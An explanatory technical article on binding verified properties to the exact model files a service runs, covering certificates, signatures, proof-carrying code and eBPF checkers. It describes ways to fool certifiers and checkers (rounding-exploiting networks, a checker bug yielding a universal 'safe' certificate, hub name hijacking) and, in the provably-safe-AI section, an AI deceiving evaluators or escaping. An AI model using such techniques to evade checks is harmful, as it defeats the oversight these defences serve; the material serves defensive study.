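# Proof-carrying models and load-time checks: tying verified properties to the exact files a machine-learning service runs

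## From a verified model to a served one: what has to hold

Usually, one organisation trains a machine-learning model, a public hub such as Hugging Face stores its files, and another company downloads them, often converts them to a different format, and runs them on its own machines. Along the way, people may claim that small changes to the input cannot alter the model's answer, that it passed some safety test, or that it came from a particular laboratory. Researchers and engineers have built several methods for tying such claims to the right files. Some ship a mathematical proof with the model. Others rely on digital signatures, on special processors that provide evidence of what they have loaded, or on checks that a serving system makes before it accepts a file.

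Suppose a developer proves that a small neural network for reading handwritten digits is robust, and uploads the network with the proof. A hosting company downloads both, converts the network to a more compact number format, and sells access to the converted network. A bank sends in pictures of cheques and, relying on the proof, assumes that a few faint pen marks cannot make the network read a 1 as a 7.

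The proof itself is short. For an image *x*, the network *N* computes ten scores and outputs the digit with the highest one, ArgMax(*N*(*x*)). Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, defines the network as robust at *x*, for a radius ε, if every image within distance ε gets the same digit:

∀x′. ‖x − x′‖₂ ≤ ε ⟹ ArgMax(N(x′)) = ArgMax(N(x))

The *margin* is the gap between the highest score and the next best. Suppose the developer proves that the margin can change by at most *L* for each unit of distance. Moving by ε then lowers it by at most *L*·ε, so any image whose margin exceeds *L*·ε is safe. If *L* is 4 and ε is 0.3, an image passes if its margin exceeds 1.2. The real check uses a separate constant for each rival digit. The developer proves the bound once, and anyone who has an image's scores can then do the comparison.

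The *artifact* is the set of files from which a serving system builds the model: weights, computation graph, tokenizer, configuration, templates and adapters. The *host* is the system that receives an artifact from someone else and decides whether to load and run it. A *certificate* is machine-checkable evidence for a stated property, shipped with the artifact; here it is the proof of *L*. The *certified function* is the mathematical function the certificate is about, usually defined over exact real numbers. The *deployed network* is the computation the serving machine performs, including rounding.

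The bank is justified in relying on the proof if four conditions hold:

1. The property is true of the certified function.
2. The claim is about this artifact.
3. The bytes that the host checked are the bytes it loaded, and they stay loaded.
4. The deployed network stays within what the certificate covers.

Any one of these can fail while the other three hold.

### A false proof

*Formal verification* means proving that a system has a property for every input in a stated range, whereas testing tries only some of them. A neural network *verifier* is a program that does this for neural networks. It is *sound* if it never reports a property as proved when some input in the range violates it. A sound verifier may still time out or stop without an answer when a property is true.

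Verifiers are complicated programs and have bugs. For *SoundnessBench*, Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) trained 26 small networks with 206 planted counterexamples, which are inputs inside the permitted range that the network gets wrong. The training was designed to make the usual attack methods miss these inputs. Any report of "verified" on such a case is false, and three well-established verifiers produced some. On one network with an average-pooling layer (a layer that slides a small window across the image and averages what is inside), both α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT "verified" all nine planted cases in one of their modes. The two tools share a library that computed wrong bounds, without warning, when the window moved by a distance other than its own width. The library's developers have since fixed the bug. Agreement between two verifiers should therefore not be taken as confirmation, since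 both may rely on the same faulty code.

Verification tools still make errors. In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) list at least one incorrect result or missing counterexample for eight of 13 tools, counting the two together. The totals range from 955 for Agate, which its author describes as unfinished, to one for the winner, α,β-CROWN, which settled 3,164 cases. α,β-CROWN's record is very good, but the totals may somewhat understate the errors, because the organisers do not usually know the right answer in advance, and a false proof can go unnoticed if no competitor finds a counterexample.

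### A true proof about another model

Even if the proof is correct, the host still has to confirm that it belongs to the files it has received. The usual tool is a *hash function*, which turns a file of any length into a short string called the *digest*. Changing a single byte changes the digest, and nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same digest, so in practice a digest identifies one exact string of bytes.

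A claim that names a file's digest is bound to that exact file (*binding by digest*). Alternatively, the recipient can derive the statement to be proved from the received files and check the certificate against that statement (*binding by re-checking*), which is the idea behind proof-carrying code.

Many deployment systems do neither and fetch a model by name. In September 2025, Unit 42, the threat-research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, showed how an attacker can exploit this. Hugging Face identifies a model by a path made up of the author's name and the model's name. Unit 42 found that when an author deletes their account, anyone can register the name again. An attacker who does so and recreates the old path can supply a new model to every system that still fetches from that path. SecurityWeek reported that the researchers demonstrated the risk on Google's Vertex AI,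 whose model catalogue can deploy directly from Hugging Face.

If this happened to the digit classifier, the proof would still be correct, but the bank's cheques would be read by a network from an unknown source. Comparing digests would catch the swap. Digests also cause a problem for the honest host in the example, because converting the file changes its digest, and a proof bound to the old digest no longer covers the converted file.

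### The right file, swapped after the check

A host can check the correct digest and still run something else if the file changes between the check and the load. According to OffSeq's *Pickle in the Middle*, a summary of another Unit 42 finding, the Python toolkit for Vertex AI had a flaw of roughly this kind. An attacker could hijack another customer's model upload by "bucket squatting", or registering in advance the name of the cloud storage bucket that the victim's software would use. Comparing digests on the developer's own disk just before uploading would not have helped, because the files there would still have matched.

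*Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a guide from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), therefore recommends verifying the files right after download and ideally again just before loading them into memory. Someone who controls the machine can still alter the model once it is in memory. A *trusted execution environment* is a protected part of a processor designed to reduce this risk. It shields the code and data inside it from the rest of the machine, including the operating system, and it can sign a statement of which code it started with. The user then has to trust the processor's manufacturer and design.

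### The right file, computing something else

Proofs about networks mostly assume exact real numbers, but computers round after almost every operation. Murray tested whether that matters, using a formally verified certifier and a digit classifier much like the one above. He added a million to every neuron in the last hidden layer, then corrected the output layer to cancel the addition. In exact arithmetic, this changes almost nothing. In 32-bit arithmetic, where numbers close to a million are a sixteenth apart, the output layer accumulates rounding errors in proportion to the inflated values, and the correction does not remove these errors.

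The tampered network still classified 98.33% of test images correctly, down from 98.40% before the tampering. The certifier still certified 9,549 of 10,000 images at radius 0.3. For 24 of those, Murray found another image within the radius that the network classifies as a different digit, and there may be more because his search was incomplete. The certification was correct for the certified function, and nobody had changed the file afterward.

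The risk may be small for models that nobody has tampered with, since the same search found nothing on three ordinarily trained networks at their standard radii. A hostile developer poses a greater risk. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) misled every verifier they tested by building networks that exploit details of the deployment environment, such as the order and precision of its arithmetic.

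Hosts also change the computation on purpose. *Quantization* stores a network's weights, and sometimes its intermediate values, in fewer bits, say 8 instead of 32, to save memory and time. It rounds each weight to the nearest value the smaller format can hold, so the quantized network computes a slightly different function from the original. An *adapter* is a small set of extra weights that a host combines with an existing model to specialise it for a task. The original weight file stays the same, so a check that covers only that file will pass, even though the answers may be quite different.

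### The supply chain behind the file

These failures are part of a wider problem. *Machine Learning Models Have a Supply Chain Problem* (Meiklejohn, Blauzvern and colleagues, 2025) compares machine learning with ordinary software. Training data roughly corresponds to a program's dependencies, training code to its source code, the training run to the build, and the trained model to the finished program. Things have gone wrong at nearly every step. ByteDance reportedly fired an intern in 2024 for interfering with a training run. Several attacks have exploited the dependencies and build systems of PyTorch and TensorFlow, frameworks for writing and training models. Researchers found 1,681 leaked access tokens for Hugging Face, any of which might let a stranger upload a model under someone else's name, and more than a hundred instances of malware on the hub. Attacks have also targeted services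 that convert models into safer file formats, which is a risk for the bank because its host converts the file.

Users mostly have to rely on the publisher's word against all this, and nothing stops publishers from lying in the model cards they write to describe their models. The standard remedy in software is a *digital signature*. The publisher uses a private key to compute a short value from a message, typically a digest, and anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the holder of the private key signed exactly that message. Hugging Face lets publishers sign their uploads, but Meiklejohn and colleagues cite research that puts adoption at fewer than 2% of models. According to CoSAI, NVIDIA has signed all of its own models in its NGC catalogue since March 2025.

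Meiklejohn and colleagues want publishers to sign their models and record each signature in a public log that nobody can alter without detection. Such logs use a *Merkle tree*, which is built by hashing each entry, then repeatedly hashing the digests together in pairs until a single digest, the root, remains. Showing that an entry is in the log requires only the neighbouring digests on its path to the root, or ten digests for a log of 1,024 entries.

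The paper itself lists the main objections: these may not be the most urgent problems, the tools are changing too quickly to settle on a solution, and checking adds too much overhead. It also reports measurements of that overhead. On a large server, hashing the 30 gigabytes of Llama-3.1-8B took about a second, and hashing the 2,276 gigabytes of Llama-3.1-405B took 32 minutes. Signing added about half a second in either case, and verifying a signature took around six milliseconds on top of the hashing. For most models, then, overhead is a weak objection, though a host that often restarts a very large model would notice the half hour.

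### Integrity, provenance and property

It is easy to read too much into a signature, because people use signatures to support three different kinds of claim. *Integrity* means that the files have not changed since somebody computed their digest. *Provenance* covers who made the files, by what process and from which inputs. A *property* is something true of the model itself, such as robustness or a benchmark score. The bank cares about a property, but a plain signature on the digit classifier shows only the files' integrity and the signer's identity.

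A correctly signed model can behave in any way that a network of its size can. As Meiklejohn and colleagues put it, a signature alone gives the user "no information about what a model actually does". Signing takes a digest of the weights as its input and does not involve running the model, so the signature will verify whatever behaviour the weights produce. If Murray's tampered classifier were signed, it would pass as easily as the original.

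Software packages can carry valid provenance records and still contain malware. On May 11, 2026, according to CybelAngel's *TanStack Npm Supply-Chain Attack*, attackers used TanStack's own release system to publish 84 malicious versions of 42 JavaScript packages. All of them had valid provenance records in SLSA, a widely used format for documenting how software was built. Three weeks later, the same thing happened to at least 32 packages published under a Red Hat name, after attackers took over an employee's account. Unit 42 notes that the provenance was accurate, because the official system had built those packages, including the malware.

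A publisher can also sign a claim about a property. The signed claim is an *attestation*, an authenticated statement that something is true of the artifact with a given digest. If a laboratory signs the statement that a model scored 90% on a safety test, the signature establishes that the laboratory made the statement, but whether the statement is true depends on the laboratory's competence and honesty. CoSAI openly accepts this dependence. In its scheme, users decide whose claims to trust, and they trust an author less once a claim turns out to be false.

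A host can check a certificate without trusting whoever produced it, but it must still trust other things, including the checking program and the machine that runs it. The *trusted base* is everything that must work correctly for the guarantee to hold but that the check does not test.

Checking a certificate also tends to require the weights, which many companies keep secret. A *zero-knowledge proof* is a cryptographic method for convincing someone that a statement about hidden data is true without revealing anything else about the data. A company could use one to show, for instance, that an answer came from the network with a particular digest. But when Meiklejohn and colleagues surveyed systems that use such proofs to show that a company trained a model correctly, they found none that had scaled to large models with reasonable proof sizes and running times.

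## Proof-carrying code: the host checks the proof against the code

An operating system's kernel has full access to the machine's memory, so faulty or hostile code inside it can read or corrupt anything. Application developers sometimes want to run their code there anyway, because it is faster. Necula and Lee (1996), in *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking*, proposed that whoever supplies such code should also supply a formal proof that it is safe. The kernel checks the proof once, before running the code, and needs no safety checks while the code runs. They called this *proof-carrying code*. The kernel is the host, and the application that supplies the code is the *producer*.

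### How the scheme works

The host first publishes a *safety policy*, which defines what counts as safe. The policy contains the rules of inference that a proof may use, a *precondition* stating what the host guarantees when it calls the code, and a procedure for turning any program into a logical statement called the *safety predicate*. If the predicate is true, the program never breaks the policy.

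The producer compiles the program, computes its safety predicate, proves the predicate, and sends the host the machine code and the proof. The host computes the predicate again from the code it received, then checks the producer's proof against this predicate using a *proof checker*, a small program that determines whether a proof establishes a given statement without searching for the proof itself.

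Necula and Lee illustrate this with a kernel that keeps a table with an entry for each process. An entry consists of two 8-byte words, a tag and a data word. A process may read both words of its own entry, but may change the data word only if the tag is not zero. It may not touch anyone else's entry. The kernel puts the address of the entry in register r0 and then calls the process's code. Leaving out one technical condition, the precondition is:

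rd(r0) ∧ rd(r0 + 8) ∧ (mem(r0) ≠ 0 ⟹ wr(r0 + 8))

Here rd(a) means that the code may read address a, wr(a) means that it may write there, and mem(a) is the content of that address. The process supplies this program, which adds one to the data word if the tag permits it:

| Line | Instruction | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | ADDQ r0, 8, r1 | put the address of the data word in r1 |
| 2 | LDQ r0, 8(r0) | load the data word into r0 |
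| 3 | LDQ r2, -8(r1) | load the tag into r2 |
| 4 | ADDQ r0, 1, r0 | add one to the data |
| 5 | BEQ r2, L1 | if the tag is zero, skip to the end |
| 6 | STQ r0, 0(r1) | write the data word back |
| L1 | RET | return |

The host computes the safety predicate by working backwards from the last line. Line 6 writes to the address in r1, so it is safe only if wr(r1) holds. Line 5 skips the write when r2 is zero, which weakens the requirement to r2 ≠ 0 ⟹ wr(r1). Line 4 changes only the value to be written, so it adds nothing. Line 3 reads from r1 − 8, which adds the requirement rd(r1 − 8), and it puts the content of that address in r2, so the host replaces r2 with mem(r1 − 8). Line 2 adds rd(r0 + 8). Line 1 sets r1 to r0 + 8, and the host makes that substitution everywhere. With the precondition in front, the result is:

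For all r0 and mem: precondition ⟹ rd(r0 + 8) ∧ rd(r0 + 8 − 8) ∧ (mem(r0 + 8 − 8) ≠ 0 ⟹ wr(r0 + 8))

The proof is easy. Since r0 + 8 − 8 equals r0, every part of the conclusion already appears in the precondition. However, the processor's arithmetic wraps around at 2⁶⁴, so the rule for cancelling the 8s applies only if r0 holds a valid 64-bit number. The technical condition omitted above guarantees that.

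Necula and Lee write their proofs in the Edinburgh Logical Framework, a formal language in which each statement corresponds to a type and a proof of the statement is an expression of that type. To check a proof, the host works out the expression's type and compares it with the safety predicate, much as a compiler checks that a function declared to return a number does return one. Their checker is about five pages of C, and anyone who distrusts it can write their own. It validated this proof in 1.4 milliseconds.

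They also prove that a program with a valid proof never makes a forbidden memory access. This theorem is about a simplified mathematical model of the processor, which halts at any forbidden access and leaves out caches, timing and interrupts. The real chip does not halt at forbidden accesses, but it does not need to if the proof shows that the program never attempts one.

### The packet-filter experiment

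The main test used *packet filters*, small routines that check each incoming network packet to determine whether an application should receive it. Necula and Lee wrote four of them by hand in assembly language. The safety policy allowed a filter to read only the packet and a small scratch area, write only to the scratch area, and jump only forward, so it always finished.

| Filter accepts | Instructions | Size with proof (bytes) | Validation time (ms) |
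|---|---|---|---|
| all IP packets | 8 | 385 | 0.78 |
| IP packets from a given network | 15 | 516 | 1.07 |
| IP or ARP packets between two given networks | 47 | 1,024 | 2.35 |
| TCP packets for a given port | 28 | 814 | 1.71 |

The standard alternative at the time was the BSD Packet Filter, which interprets a filter one instruction at a time and checks its memory accesses as it runs. It was about ten times slower per packet than the proof-carrying version, but took almost no time to start. For the TCP filter, the proof-carrying version made up for its validation time after 1,200 packets, or a little over a second of traffic on the network the researchers measured. It took 28,000 packets to make up that time against software fault isolation, a faster alternative that inserts extra instructions to keep the code's memory accesses within bounds.

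Producing the proofs took much longer than checking them. Necula and Lee's theorem prover, which they call a toy, took five to ten seconds per filter and sometimes got stuck until the programmer added a new fact about arithmetic. Loops were harder, because a proof about a loop normally needs a *loop invariant*, a statement that is true on every pass through the loop. Necula and Lee had to write the invariants by hand for a 39-instruction checksum routine, though the host could still check the finished proof in 3.6 milliseconds.

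### Tampering, and two kinds of binding

Suppose an attacker alters the table program on its way to the kernel, so that line 4 adds two instead of one. The safety predicate does not include the number being added, so it stays the same, the old proof is still valid, and the kernel runs the altered program. If the attacker instead deletes line 5, the program writes to the data word regardless of the tag. The new predicate requires wr(r0 + 8) unconditionally, which does not follow from the precondition, so the kernel rejects the program.

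Necula and Lee call their binaries "completely tamper-proof" because any alteration is either detected or harmless. Harmless means only that the altered program still meets the host's policy. It could still behave differently from the original, for example by increasing a process's counter by two instead of one.

This is binding by re-checking at work. Under binding by digest, the host would instead accept a claim if the digests matched and it trusted whoever signed the claim. The two methods disagree in several cases:

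| What the host receives | Binding by digest | Binding by re-checking |
|---|---|---|
| the original program with its proof | accepts | accepts |
| the program altered to add two | rejects | accepts |
| the program without the tag test | rejects | rejects |
| an unsafe program that a trusted publisher has signed as safe | accepts | rejects |
| a safe, signed program whose proof is missing or damaged | accepts | rejects |

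Necula and Lee prefer proofs to signatures mainly for the reason in the fourth row, that an unsafe program is as easy to sign as a safe one. Proofs also spare the host the work of managing keys. But the second row matters too if the host cares about anything the policy leaves out, such as whether the program does its job, because re-checking then gives it no protection against a substitution. A host can use both methods, so that an attacker has to get past both.

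### Load-time checking in Linux

Linux has a widely used load-time check of this general kind. *eBPF*, which grew out of the BSD Packet Filter, lets applications run small programs inside the kernel for networking, monitoring and security. When an application asks to load a program, the kernel's eBPF verifier examines the bytecode and tries to establish that the program accesses memory safely and always terminates. The kernel compiles the program to machine code and runs it only if the verifier succeeds.

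Ordinarily, the application supplies no proof, so the verifier has to do all the analysis itself. It follows each path through the program and tracks the range of values each register could hold. Tracking ranges is quick, but it loses the relationships between registers, so the verifier rejects some safe programs.

*Keel* (Cai, Chang and Nagarakatte, 2026) gives the example of a program with an 800-byte buffer. The program first writes *u* bytes, where *u* can be anything from 0 to 800. It then writes at most 800 − *u* more bytes, starting at position *u*. The second write can never go past byte 800, because *u* + (800 − *u*) = 800. But the verifier records only that the starting position and the length each lie between 0 and 800. It adds the two ranges, calculates that the write might reach byte 1,600, and rejects the program.

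Putting a much more powerful reasoning tool in the kernel would add hundreds of thousands of lines of code that must be trusted. Sun (2025), in a set of proposed kernel patches titled *bpf: Introduce proof-based verifier enhancement*, moves the reasoning outside the kernel instead. When the verifier can't show that a safety condition holds, the kernel generates a formula stating that the program reaches this point and violates the condition. An ordinary program outside the kernel then uses a large automated solver to look for a proof that the formula can never be true. A checker of about 5,000 lines inside the kernel checks the proof, and if it is valid, the verifier continues. For the 800-byte buffer, the proof has 33 steps and is 852 bytes long.

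This is binding by re-checking, because the kernel builds the formula from the bytecode it received and the outside program cannot change what must be proved. Sun reports that the system accepted 403 of 512 safe programs that the verifier had previously rejected. The largest proofs, at about 8 megabytes, took up to three seconds to check. Sun posted the patches as a request for comments, and Starovoitov (2025), who maintains eBPF, asked on the kernel mailing list which specific gaps in the verifier had caused the rejections. The question is reasonable because, if there were only a few gaps, fixing them directly might be simpler.

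Other researchers divide the work differently. Cai and colleagues describe a related system in which the compiler produces the proofs in advance and stores them in the program file, much as in the 1996 scheme. In *VEP*, by Wu, Feng and colleagues, programmers annotate their code, and a small checker then tests the resulting proof against the bytecode. *Proof-Carrying Verification for eBPF* (Fink, 2026) describes an early prototype in which the certificate supplies the loop invariants, so the kernel never has to find them. The kernel checks that each invariant holds when the loop begins, that one pass through the loop preserves it, and that it is strong enough to justify every memory access.

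Linux developers are also working on signatures for eBPF programs. In *Signed BPF + IPE Policies*, Singh (2026) proposes patches that would let the kernel's security modules act on the result of a signature check. LWN, a Linux news site, quotes another developer who says some users need strict audit trails. A signature helps with auditing because it identifies who supplied a program, which a safety proof does not.

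### Bugs in the proof checker

In all of these systems the proof checker is part of the trusted base, and 5,000 lines of code can easily contain mistakes. Cai and colleagues found 13 bugs in Sun's checker when they tried to write a formally verified replacement. For some proof steps, the checker accepted the conclusion the user supplied without checking it. These steps made up 7.2% of the proof steps in the programs Sun used for his evaluation.

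Another bug was in a rule that replaces a comparison between two products, *y·a* < *x·a*, with a simpler formula about the order of *x* and *y* and the sign of *a*. The replacement is correct for ordinary integers but can fail for integers stored in a fixed number of bits. In signed 8-bit arithmetic, 64 × 2 wraps around to −128. With *y* = 64, *x* = 0 and *a* = 2, the original comparison becomes −128 < 0, which is true, while the simplified formula is false. The rule therefore equates a true statement with a false one, and an attacker can prove anything from that contradiction. Cai and colleagues used it to build a 13-step certificate that the checker accepted as proof that any program was safe. Necula and Lee's condition that r0 must hold a valid 64-bit number guards against the same kind of mistake.

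Keel, the replacement checker, comes with a machine-checked proof that it accepts a certificate only if the formula is impossible to satisfy. It also runs somewhat faster than the original. Its trusted base still includes the part of the eBPF verifier that builds the formula, the mathematical definitions of the arithmetic, and the C compiler. If the verifier builds the wrong formula, Keel can correctly accept a proof of the wrong claim.

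### Three premises for models

To use the same scheme for machine-learning models, a host has to be able to rely on three premises:

1. Checking a proof is much cheaper than finding one.
2. The host can state the property it wants.
3. The host's formal account of the artifact matches what the machine does.

If all the premises hold, the host can accept a model from a stranger and still rely on the property. The first premise clearly held for packet filters, where finding a proof took thousands of times longer than checking it, but it may not hold elsewhere. According to Cai and colleagues, an earlier attempt to bring proof-carrying code to eBPF ended after its proofs proved very large. For neural networks, the resources needed depend heavily on the size of the network and the kind of proof. The third premise fails for Murray's tampered digit classifier, where rounding made the deployed network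 differ from the certified function.

The second premise was easy to overlook in 1996 because the kernel's designers could say fairly precisely which memory addresses a program must stay within. The policy for a modern kernel is harder to specify. Fink calls the shared safety policy "a central design problem", since it has to cover every instruction, every kernel function a program may call and every resource it may hold, and must be updated as these change. With machine-learning models, the more basic problem is that it may not be possible to write down the desired property at all.

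### Can the host state what it wants?

*Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) makes the most ambitious case for proof-carrying AI. It proposes that powerful AI systems run only if they carry proofs that they meet human requirements, on hardware that cannot run anything else. Even an AI that could deceive its human evaluators cannot produce a valid proof of a false statement. Checking proofs is also simple. The paper cites a 300-line Python program that can verify proofs in standard mathematics.

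Tegmark and Omohundro divide the task into four steps: discovering the algorithms and knowledge that the system needs, writing a specification of what it must and must not do, writing code that meets the specification, and proving that the code meets it. AI can do most of this work, since the host does not need to trust whoever wrote the code or the proof. But they want humans to keep control of the specification, with AI helping to make sure that it leaves nothing out, and they do not let AI write the proof checker.

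They also argue that only proof is enough. By Gödel's completeness theorem, a statement that is true in every model of a theory has a proof. A computer has only finitely many states, so, they reason, if one of its safety properties has no proof, there must be some way to violate it, and a sufficiently capable AI may find it. This is right in principle, since one could check every state. But the shortest proof may be too long for anyone to find, so the property could hold even though nobody can prove it. The argument also leaves open where the statement of the property comes from.

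Tegmark and Omohundro do not expect the systems carrying these proofs to be neural networks, which they consider too messy to verify easily. They would use a neural network to discover a good algorithm, then extract the algorithm as conventional code and prove properties of that code. The talk *Provably Safe AI* includes a toy example in which an automated tool examined a network that had learned to add numbers and wrote a Python program that did the same. The researchers then used a verification language called Dafny to prove that the program adds any numbers correctly. Doing the same for a language model would be much harder. If the approach worked, the host would run the extracted code instead of the trained network.

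In 2023, Tegmark and Omohundro thought that writing the code and proving it correct were the two really hard steps. AI has since become much more useful for both. Cai and colleagues used Claude Code and Gemini to help develop Keel and its proofs. The two largest proofs total about 65,000 lines. They did not have to trust these tools, because Lean, the proof language they used, checks every proof. But they chose the goals and theorems themselves, and better theorem provers would not remove the need for that choice.

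Stating the theorem may be the hardest part for the risks that worry people most. Tegmark and Omohundro want DNA synthesis machines to require a proof of safety before they operate. Someone would have to define which sequences are dangerous, which depends on what a new virus would do inside a human body, and biologists have no model that can reliably predict that from a genome. Defining a chatbot that never misleads anyone is no easier. A true sentence or a genuine photograph can mislead out of context, so the harm depends on people and circumstances that no formal description of the chatbot includes.

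The problem arises even if we consider only software, because a well-formed request can trigger a bug in a remote server. To prove that a program will never damage another computer, one would need a formal description of every computer it might contact, including any undiscovered bugs. A policy that keeps a program within its own memory is much easier to write, because it only has to describe the program and its host.

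In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds (2024) says he likes formal verification and wants it in a broad portfolio of approaches, but thinks many papers substantially over-claim.

Defenders can reply that engineers don't have to verify systems as they find them, because they can design systems whose important properties are easy to state. Tegmark and Omohundro suggest starting with problems that already have clear specifications, such as making it impossible to get into a computer without valid credentials. Similarly, a DNA synthesis machine could carry a proof that it will make only sequences that a named authority has approved. The proof is about the machine, so it doesn't require simulating a human body. The authority would still have to work out which sequences are safe, and could get it wrong, but an AI that controlled the machine's inputs could not make it produce an unapproved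 sequence.

Another possible reply is to prove only that the probability of a bad outcome will stay below a specified limit, which Tegmark and Omohundro list as a problem for future research. Such a proof would be useful in a well-understood setting. For a new virus or a political rumour, though, the probability would come from a model of the world, so the proof would be only as reliable as that model.

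These replies are good arguments for proving narrower properties, especially of the computers and access controls that surround an AI system. They do not show that a developer could use proof to guarantee that an AI "never lies, never escapes and never invents bioweapons", because nobody has formally defined lying or inventing bioweapons in a way that covers the cases people care about.

The bank's digit classifier has a milder version of the same problem. The bank wants the network to read cheques correctly, but nobody can write down a formal definition of a handwritten 7, which is why people train networks for the job. The host can state robustness formally, but robustness is only part of what the bank wants. A network that answers 3 to every image is perfectly robust, because changing the input never changes its answer. An attacker could therefore replace the classifier with this network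 and attach a valid proof of robustness, and a host that only re-checks the proof would accept it.

The host can deal with this by testing the network on some real cheques, or by relying on a signed accuracy score for a file with that digest. Either would expose a network that always answers 3, but would not prove that the network reads well. By contrast, the bound *L* on how quickly the margin can change depends only on the network's weights and structure, so the host can state it exactly from the files it has received, without defining what a 7 looks like.

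## Certificates that a host can re-check for a neural network

The bound *L* is one property that a host can state exactly from the files. Another is that no input in a given region produces a bad output, where ranges of numbers define both the region and the bad outputs. The digit classifier's robustness is a property of this kind, and its region allows a small range for each pixel of a scanned image.

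To prove that a neural network has a given property, a verifier expresses the conditions for a counterexample as equations and inequalities, then shows that they have no solution. For some networks, it can also produce a proof that a much simpler program can check.

### A network as a set of constraints

Desmartin, Isac and colleagues (2024), in *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification*, illustrate this with a network that has two inputs, two hidden neurons and one output. Each hidden neuron computes a weighted sum of the inputs and then applies a *ReLU* (rectified linear unit), which leaves a positive number unchanged and replaces a negative one with zero:

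- z₁ = 2x₁ + x₂ and f₁ = ReLU(z₁)
- z₂ = x₂ − x₁ and f₂ = ReLU(z₂)
- y = 2f₂ − f₁

Both inputs lie between 0 and 1, and an output *y* between 4 and 5 is bad. A counterexample assigns values to all seven variables that satisfy all of these conditions.

The weighted sums are linear equations. Each ReLU is nonlinear but has two linear pieces: either z ≥ 0 and f = z, or z ≤ 0 and f = 0. Larger networks built from weighted sums and ReLUs have the same form, with more equations.

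The verifier also computes a range for each variable by propagating the input ranges through the network. Since x₂ − x₁ lies between −1 and 1, f₂ lies between 0 and 1. Similarly, f₁ lies between 0 and 3.

### One vector as a proof

In this example, the last equation is enough to rule out a counterexample. It requires 2f₂ − f₁ − y to equal 0, but f₂ is at most 1, f₁ is at least 0, and a bad *y* is at least 4, so the expression is at most 2 − 0 − 4 = −2.

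A proof usually has to combine several equations. The verifier multiplies each equation by a number and adds the results, and the list of multipliers is the certificate. In this example the list is (0, 0, 1), because the proof uses only the third equation, multiplied by 1.

In general, write the equations as A·v = 0, where *v* lists all the variables and each variable vᵢ lies between a lower bound lᵢ and an upper bound uᵢ. A certificate is a vector *w* with one entry per equation. The checker multiplies *w* by A, which gives a coefficient αᵢ for each variable, and then computes the largest value the combined expression could take. A positive coefficient contributes most at the variable's upper bound, and a negative one at its lower bound, so the checker accepts if

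Σ(αᵢ > 0) αᵢuᵢ + Σ(αᵢ < 0) αᵢlᵢ < 0

Any real solution would make the combined expression exactly 0, so a negative maximum rules out every solution.

The *Farkas lemma*, a classical theorem about linear systems, guarantees that if the equations and bounds have no solution, some vector *w* proves it. Finding *w* can take a sophisticated solver, but the checker only has to multiply, add and compare.

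### Changing one weight

Suppose someone changes the weight on f₂ in the last equation from 2 to another value and sends the new network with the old certificate. The host builds the equations from the file it received and applies the same vector. The maximum is now the new weight minus 4, and the highest output the network can produce is the new weight minus 1, at x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 1.

| Weight on f₂ | Maximum computed by the checker | Old certificate | Highest possible *y* | Property |
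|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (original) | −2 | passes | 1 | true |
| 2.5 | −1.5 | passes | 1.5 | true |
| 4 | 0 | fails | 3 | true |
| 6 | 2 | fails | 5 | false |

A digest check would reject all three altered files. Re-checking accepts the file with a weight of 2.5, because the old argument still works for it. It also rejects the file with a weight of 4, even though that network is safe, because the old argument is too crude to show it. This false rejection wastes some of the producer's time but does not endanger the host.

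The last network's output is bad only in a triangle that covers 1.25% of the input square, so 100 random tests would miss the problem about 28% of the time.

The host must compute both the equations and the bounds itself. Even with the vector (0, 0, 1), the proof depends on the first layer's weights, because it relies on f₂ being at most 1. If an attacker changes z₂ to 3x₂ − x₁, f₂ can reach 3, and the inputs x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 1 give an output of 5. A host that took the old bound from the certificate would still compute −2 and accept this network.

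### When one vector is not enough

The network with a weight of 4 is safe, but the ranges alone don't prove it, because they allow f₂ = 1 and f₁ = 0 at the same time, which the network can never produce.

The verifier can use the fact that z₁ is never negative, so that f₁ = z₁. It can then split the problem on the second neuron:

- If the neuron is off, f₂ = 0. The last equation alone gives a maximum of 0 − 0 − 4 = −4.
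- If it is on, f₂ = z₂. With z₁ − f₁ = 0 and z₂ − f₂ = 0 added as a fourth and fifth equation, the vector (−1, 4, 1, −1, 4) cancels all the hidden variables and leaves 3x₂ − 6x₁ − y. This is at most 3 − 0 − 4 = −1.

The two cases cover every possibility and neither has a solution, so the property is true. The certificate is now a small tree with one split and a vector at each of its two leaves. Desmartin and colleagues' verifier, Marabou, also makes a split on the original network, although a single vector would have been enough.

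Larger networks may need many more splits. Each split can double the number of cases, so 30 undecided neurons could lead to about a billion leaves. Verifiers therefore try to narrow the ranges first, because a neuron whose input is always positive, or always negative, needs no split. Marabou uses eight rules for passing a narrower range from one side of a ReLU to the other. Under one rule, if z is at most some non-negative number, so is f. When Marabou applies a rule, it records a vector that proves the range it started from, so a checker can confirm that step too.

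### Why the host should not just trust the verifier

Anyone can check a claim that a property is false by running the network on the counterexample, but a claim that the property is true comes with no such test. The host could rerun the verifier, but that would repeat the whole search and require trusting a large program. Verifiers have bugs, as the planted counterexamples in *SoundnessBench* showed, and most compute with rounded numbers, which can make a bound look slightly tighter than it is.

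A tool can report a property as verified without proving it. SobolBox, an entrant in the 2026 verification competition, samples many inputs and searches for the most extreme outputs. If the extremes it finds are safe, it may report that the property is true. Its author calls these reports "high-confidence but unsound" because the search may have missed a worse input. According to Ladner and colleagues, SobolBox reported 204 properties as true.

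Vibecheck finished second overall, and its developers built it in two months with Claude Code, an AI coding tool. The organisers recorded no incorrect results for it. Still, a host might reasonably hesitate to rely on thousands of lines of mathematical code that an AI wrote recently. If Vibecheck produced certificates, it would matter much less who wrote it or how.

Desmartin and colleagues follow proof-carrying code and prove properties of a small checker instead of the verifier itself. They consider it close to infeasible to prove the correctness of a mature verifier such as Marabou, which is a complex library that runs on several platforms.

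### Imarabou, a checker with a verified core

In 2022, Isac and three colleagues extended Marabou so that it produces proof trees. Marabou solves its linear problems with the *simplex algorithm*, a standard method that repeatedly rewrites the equations. The extension tracks how Marabou derived each bound from the original equations, and this record supplies the vectors for the leaves. The researchers also wrote a checker in C++, but it used rounded arithmetic, so it could make the same kind of rounding error it was meant to catch.

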